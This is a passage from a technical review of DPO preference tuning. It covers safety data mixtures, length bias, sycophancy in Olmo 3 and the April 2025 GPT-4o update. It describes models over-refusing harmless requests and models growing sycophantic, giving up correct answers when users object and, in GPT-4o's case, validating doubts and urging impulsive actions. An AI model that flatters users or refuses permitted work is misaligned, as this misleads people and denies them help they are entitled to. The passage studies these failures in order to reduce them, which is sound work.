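Advice conflicts on whether to add harmless requests with helpful answers, which is the obvious remedy. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) compares 15 mixtures using the same model and training settings, and finds the best balance with 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 examples against over-refusal. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues advise against mixing in harmless requests, but their main aim was resistance to jailbreaks. The balanced mixture is easier to justify for a developer who cares about both kinds of error, because some of its examples reward answering.

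The wording of the safe answers used in training also affects how often models refuse harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares models trained on statements of refusal, on the reasons for refusing, or on both. The models trained only on reasons made the fewest false refusals at every training set size from 256 to 2,048 examples. This suggests that models easily carry over a stock phrase such as "I cannot help with that" to harmless requests, whereas a reason ties the refusal to what is dangerous. A search for stock phrases might miss refusals that consist only of reasons, so this comparison needs a judge that reads the whole answer.

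### How a small preference for length grows

People who compare answers often choose the longer one. DPO can't tell whether they chose it for its length or because it was better. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, calculate what such a bias does to the model. Suppose annotators judge as if a feature, such as extra length, added $c$ to an answer's reward. The formula for the best model divides rewards by β, so the bias multiplies the odds of an answer with the feature, compared with an otherwise equal answer without it, by

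$$e^{c/\beta}$$

If the longer of two equally good answers wins 55% of the time, $c$ is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. The odds of the longer answer then grow by a factor of 1.5 at β = 0.5, 7.4 at β = 0.1 and 55 at β = 0.05. A slight bias in the labels can produce a strong bias in the model, although a short training run may stop well before this limit.

The measured effect is in the predicted direction. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train a 2.8B Pythia model on HH-RLHF, where preferred answers average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. The model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data, and lower values of β produced longer answers.

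Ferrara and colleagues also introduced a bias unrelated to quality. They signed each answer with a first name and simulated annotators who favoured certain groups of names. In pairs that differed only in the name, one favoured group won about 67% of the time. After DPO, a 0.5B Qwen model chose a name from that group with 99% probability, up from 52%.

A later experiment used MultiPref, a data set with judgements from 227 real annotators. When one answer was at least one and a half times as long as the other, the annotators preferred it about 73% of the time. DPO lengthened the average answer from 289 to 385 tokens in the 0.5B model and from 310 to 378 in an 8B Llama model. The annotators favoured Markdown formatting just as strongly, yet DPO raised its use by less than the margin of error. The size of a bias in the labels is therefore not enough to predict how much the model's behaviour will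 change.

One possible reason length is so easily affected is that DPO sums log-probabilities over tokens, so the same change per token gives a long preferred answer a larger margin. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also argues that pairs with a large difference in length affect DPO most.

Discarding the pairs with longer preferred answers, or those with shorter ones, doesn't solve the problem. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) splits UltraFeedback into these two types. Training on each part gave different results, and training on the full mixture gave the best average score. The pairs with shorter preferred answers seem to limit the effect of the others.

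### Comparing answers of equal length

Longer answers can also inflate a model's measured improvement, since judge models tend to favour length as people do. AlpacaEval 2 corrects for this by estimating how often a model would win if its answers were as long as those of the model it is compared with. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) instead compares answers of similar length directly. For the three Tülu 2 models, DPO's gain was smaller on this test:

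| Tülu 2 model | Gain on the ordinary test | Gain at similar length | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 4.73 | 3.20 | 32% |
| 13B | 6.47 | 5.10 | 21% |
| 70B | 8.33 | 6.96 | 16% |

Most of the gain remained after the length correction, so DPO had done more than teach the models to write longer answers. The correction can also change which training data look best. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o label their pairs, the resulting model's answers were about 200 characters longer than those of a model trained on labels that always favoured the larger teacher. They think this is why the GPT-4o labels did worse on AlpacaEval 2. Correcting the score does not shorten the answers users receive.

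To shorten the answers themselves, Park and colleagues add a length term to the loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta m + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

A pair now counts for less when the preferred answer is longer and for more when it is shorter. If the lengths differ by 100 tokens and α = 0.005, a pair with a longer preferred answer starts with 76% of its usual weight, and one with a shorter preferred answer starts with 124%. At α = 0.02 the figures are 24% and 176%. If the longer answer is preferred in 73% of the pairs, their combined effect still favours longer answers at α = 0.005 but favours shorter ones at α = 0.02.

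Ferrara and colleagues' results with this loss fit the calculation. At α = 0.005, the 0.5B model's answers averaged 311 tokens, still longer than before DPO. At the published value of 0.02, they fell to 138 tokens, less than half their length before DPO, and contained more Markdown than after ordinary DPO. A length correction can therefore overshoot too, and can push the model towards another feature that annotators like.

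Ferrara and colleagues think the penalty went too far even at the lower setting. They compared how accurately the model predicted annotators' choices on pairs of answers that differed greatly in length and on pairs that didn't. After ordinary DPO, the model was 13 percentage points more accurate on the pairs that differed greatly. With the length penalty, it was 4 points less accurate on them, which the team interprets as a new preference for short answers. This is weaker evidence than the collapse, because a model that ignored length would also fail to predict choices that annotators had made purely on length.

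Their method replaces the fixed penalty with a value learned during training, which absorbs part of the annotators' bias. It removed about half of the added length without moving the model further from its reference model. The developer has to decide how much length is desirable, because no method can determine this from the labels alone. Annotators who simply like long answers would make the same choices as annotators who see real value in them.

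### Flattery from pairs without flattery

In the Olmo 3 study by Blank and colleagues, DPO increased agreement with users although nobody had deliberately rewarded it. The delta learning pairs, in which Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answers and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones, caused most of the increase. When a user objects to a correct answer, Qwen3 32B abandons it in 13.6% of cases and Qwen3 0.6B in 0.6%. After DPO on these pairs alone, the Olmo model did so in about 38% of cases (35% according to the paper's text), nearly three times the rate of Qwen3 32B.

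The team trained 15 models on pairs of answers from different teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the resulting models. This fits how DPO works, since DPO trains on the difference between the two answers and can exaggerate it, as it did with bold headings.

Blank and colleagues searched the preference data for the source of the flattery. In about 260,000 pairs they found only 11 in which a user corrected a fact, and both answers accepted the correction. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, classed 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones as agreeing with the user's views. When only one of the two answers accepted a false belief, it was the preferred answer in 10.6% of cases. On the face of it, the labels trained the model to correct users. Removing up to 60,000 pairs flagged by a data-attribution method didn't reduce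 the flattery, so the tendency must be spread thinly over many pairs. Nobody yet knows which features of the answers are responsible.

Changing only the teachers reversed the effect. In the official version of Tülu 3 8B, whose pairs came from a large pool of models, DPO lowered the rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When the team kept the prompts but had the two Qwen3 models write the answers, DPO raised it to 27.0%. Six other preference losses gave rates of 32% to 45% on the Olmo data, so replacing DPO with a similar method would not have solved the problem. Blank and colleagues recommend choosing teachers that are about equally sycophantic.

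### Training against flattery

In some runs of the same experiments, the smaller teacher wrote the preferred answers. The table shows four of these runs. In three, the smaller teacher also gave in less often when a user only objected, so those three runs are a crude form of preference tuning against flattery. In the fourth, Qwen3 4B gave in slightly more often than Qwen3 14B (6.7% against 5.3%). In the table, "objection only" means that the user disputes a correct answer without naming another, and "wrong option named" means that the user insists on a particular wrong answer. An answer is unreadable if the scoring program could not extract a choice from it, and it counts as wrong.

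| Preferred over rejected teacher | Gives in, objection only | Gives in, wrong option named | MMLU | Unreadable on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12.5% | 97.5% | 56.3% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 38.1% | 98.7% | 57.7% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B over Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 96.2% | 53.8% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3 4B over 14B | 6.6% | 93.9% | 53.7% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3 0.6B over 4B | 0.5% | 44.3% | 41.4% | 11.4% |
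| Qwen3 0.6B over 32B | 0.6% | 81.7% | 39.3% | 21.3% |

The last model rarely gives in when the user merely objects, but it gives in 82% of the time when the user names a wrong option. It may simply repeat its answer when it has no alternative to copy. Its MMLU score also fell by 17 points. Much of this loss comes from long answers that hit the 16-token limit, but even among readable answers, accuracy fell from about 57% to 50%. This damage is unsurprising, because the training pairs taught the model to prefer a much weaker model's answers. The two milder runs, with Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 4B as the preferred teachers, roughly halved how often the model gave in to simple objections and lowered its MMLU score by about 2.5 points, but they did little to stop it giving in when the user named a wrong option. Qwen3 4B was not the less sycophantic teacher in its pair, so learning from a less sycophantic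 teacher can't explain the improvement in that run.

None of these figures measures over-correction, because the user objected to a correct answer on all 1,000 questions. SFT against flattery has produced models that reject most valid corrections. DPO could do the same if every preferred answer disagrees with the user, since no label would then favour accepting a correction. Including pairs in which the user is right should reduce that risk.

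### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had some 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. On the night of 27 April, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

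OpenAI describes the update as SFT followed by reinforcement learning, rather than DPO, with several reward signals scoring the model's answers. Neither of its two statements gives the learning rate or the weights of these signals, so we can't use the episode to choose β or the learning rate for DPO. It is still relevant because the new signals came from users' preferences.

OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It thought user feedback had probably added to the problem, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI gave the simpler explanation that it had focused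 too much on short-term feedback.

Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal that had helped cause the problem, so it was poorly suited to detecting flattery. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

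OpenAI had expected a fairly subtle change and did not announce it in advance. Afterwards it promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a release, and to take testers' impressions more seriously even when the metrics look good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Smaller training steps might have made the updated model less flattering, but the combined reward would still have pushed it towards flattery.

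### Which cases a gentler run could fix

Llama 70B is the model most likely to have benefited from less training. It made most of its safety gain with the first 2,000 pairs, and its refusals of harmless requests rose sharply only after that. Stopping there would have avoided most of the increase in these refusals and kept most of the safety gain. A lower learning rate might have worked too, but Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues used only one rate for each model size.

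No single learning rate would suit all their models. If each run made one pass through its data, Llama 70B trained on 4,000 pairs in about 60 steps, and a weight could move by at most 6 × 10⁻⁵. For Llama 8B, trained on 6,500 pairs, the limit was 8 × 10⁻⁵, yet its refusals stayed stable. The limit for Qwen 72B in its longest run was about 25 times that of Llama 70B, and it did not over-refuse either.

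A more cautious setting helps control answer length, but a targeted correction works better. Park and colleagues found that raising β to 0.5 shortened the answers, but a length penalty with a lower β produced answers of the same length that won clearly more comparisons, by close to 20% on HH-RLHF and 15% on Reddit summaries. The models trained with the penalty had also moved further from the starting model, so the extra movement was useful once the penalty had removed the incentive to write more.

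Flattery in Olmo 3 increased as the model learned the intended preferences. The model gave in 14.3% of the time after DPO on 10,000 delta learning pairs, 27.3% after 50,000 and 33.0% after 100,000. Its ability to rank preference pairs improved along a similar curve, so a shorter run would have reduced both. More aggressive settings didn't necessarily increase flattery. In a separate test, 24 runs with a high learning rate and a low β produced less flattery than two runs with Olmo's usual settings, although the aggressive runs trained on only the first 20 tokens of each answer.

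A developer can distinguish these situations by saving checkpoints throughout the run and testing each one for both the target behaviour and the opposite error. If the error rises only after the target behaviour has levelled off, as in Llama 70B, the simplest fix is to use an earlier checkpoint. If both rise together from the start, as in Olmo 3, the developer needs different preference pairs.
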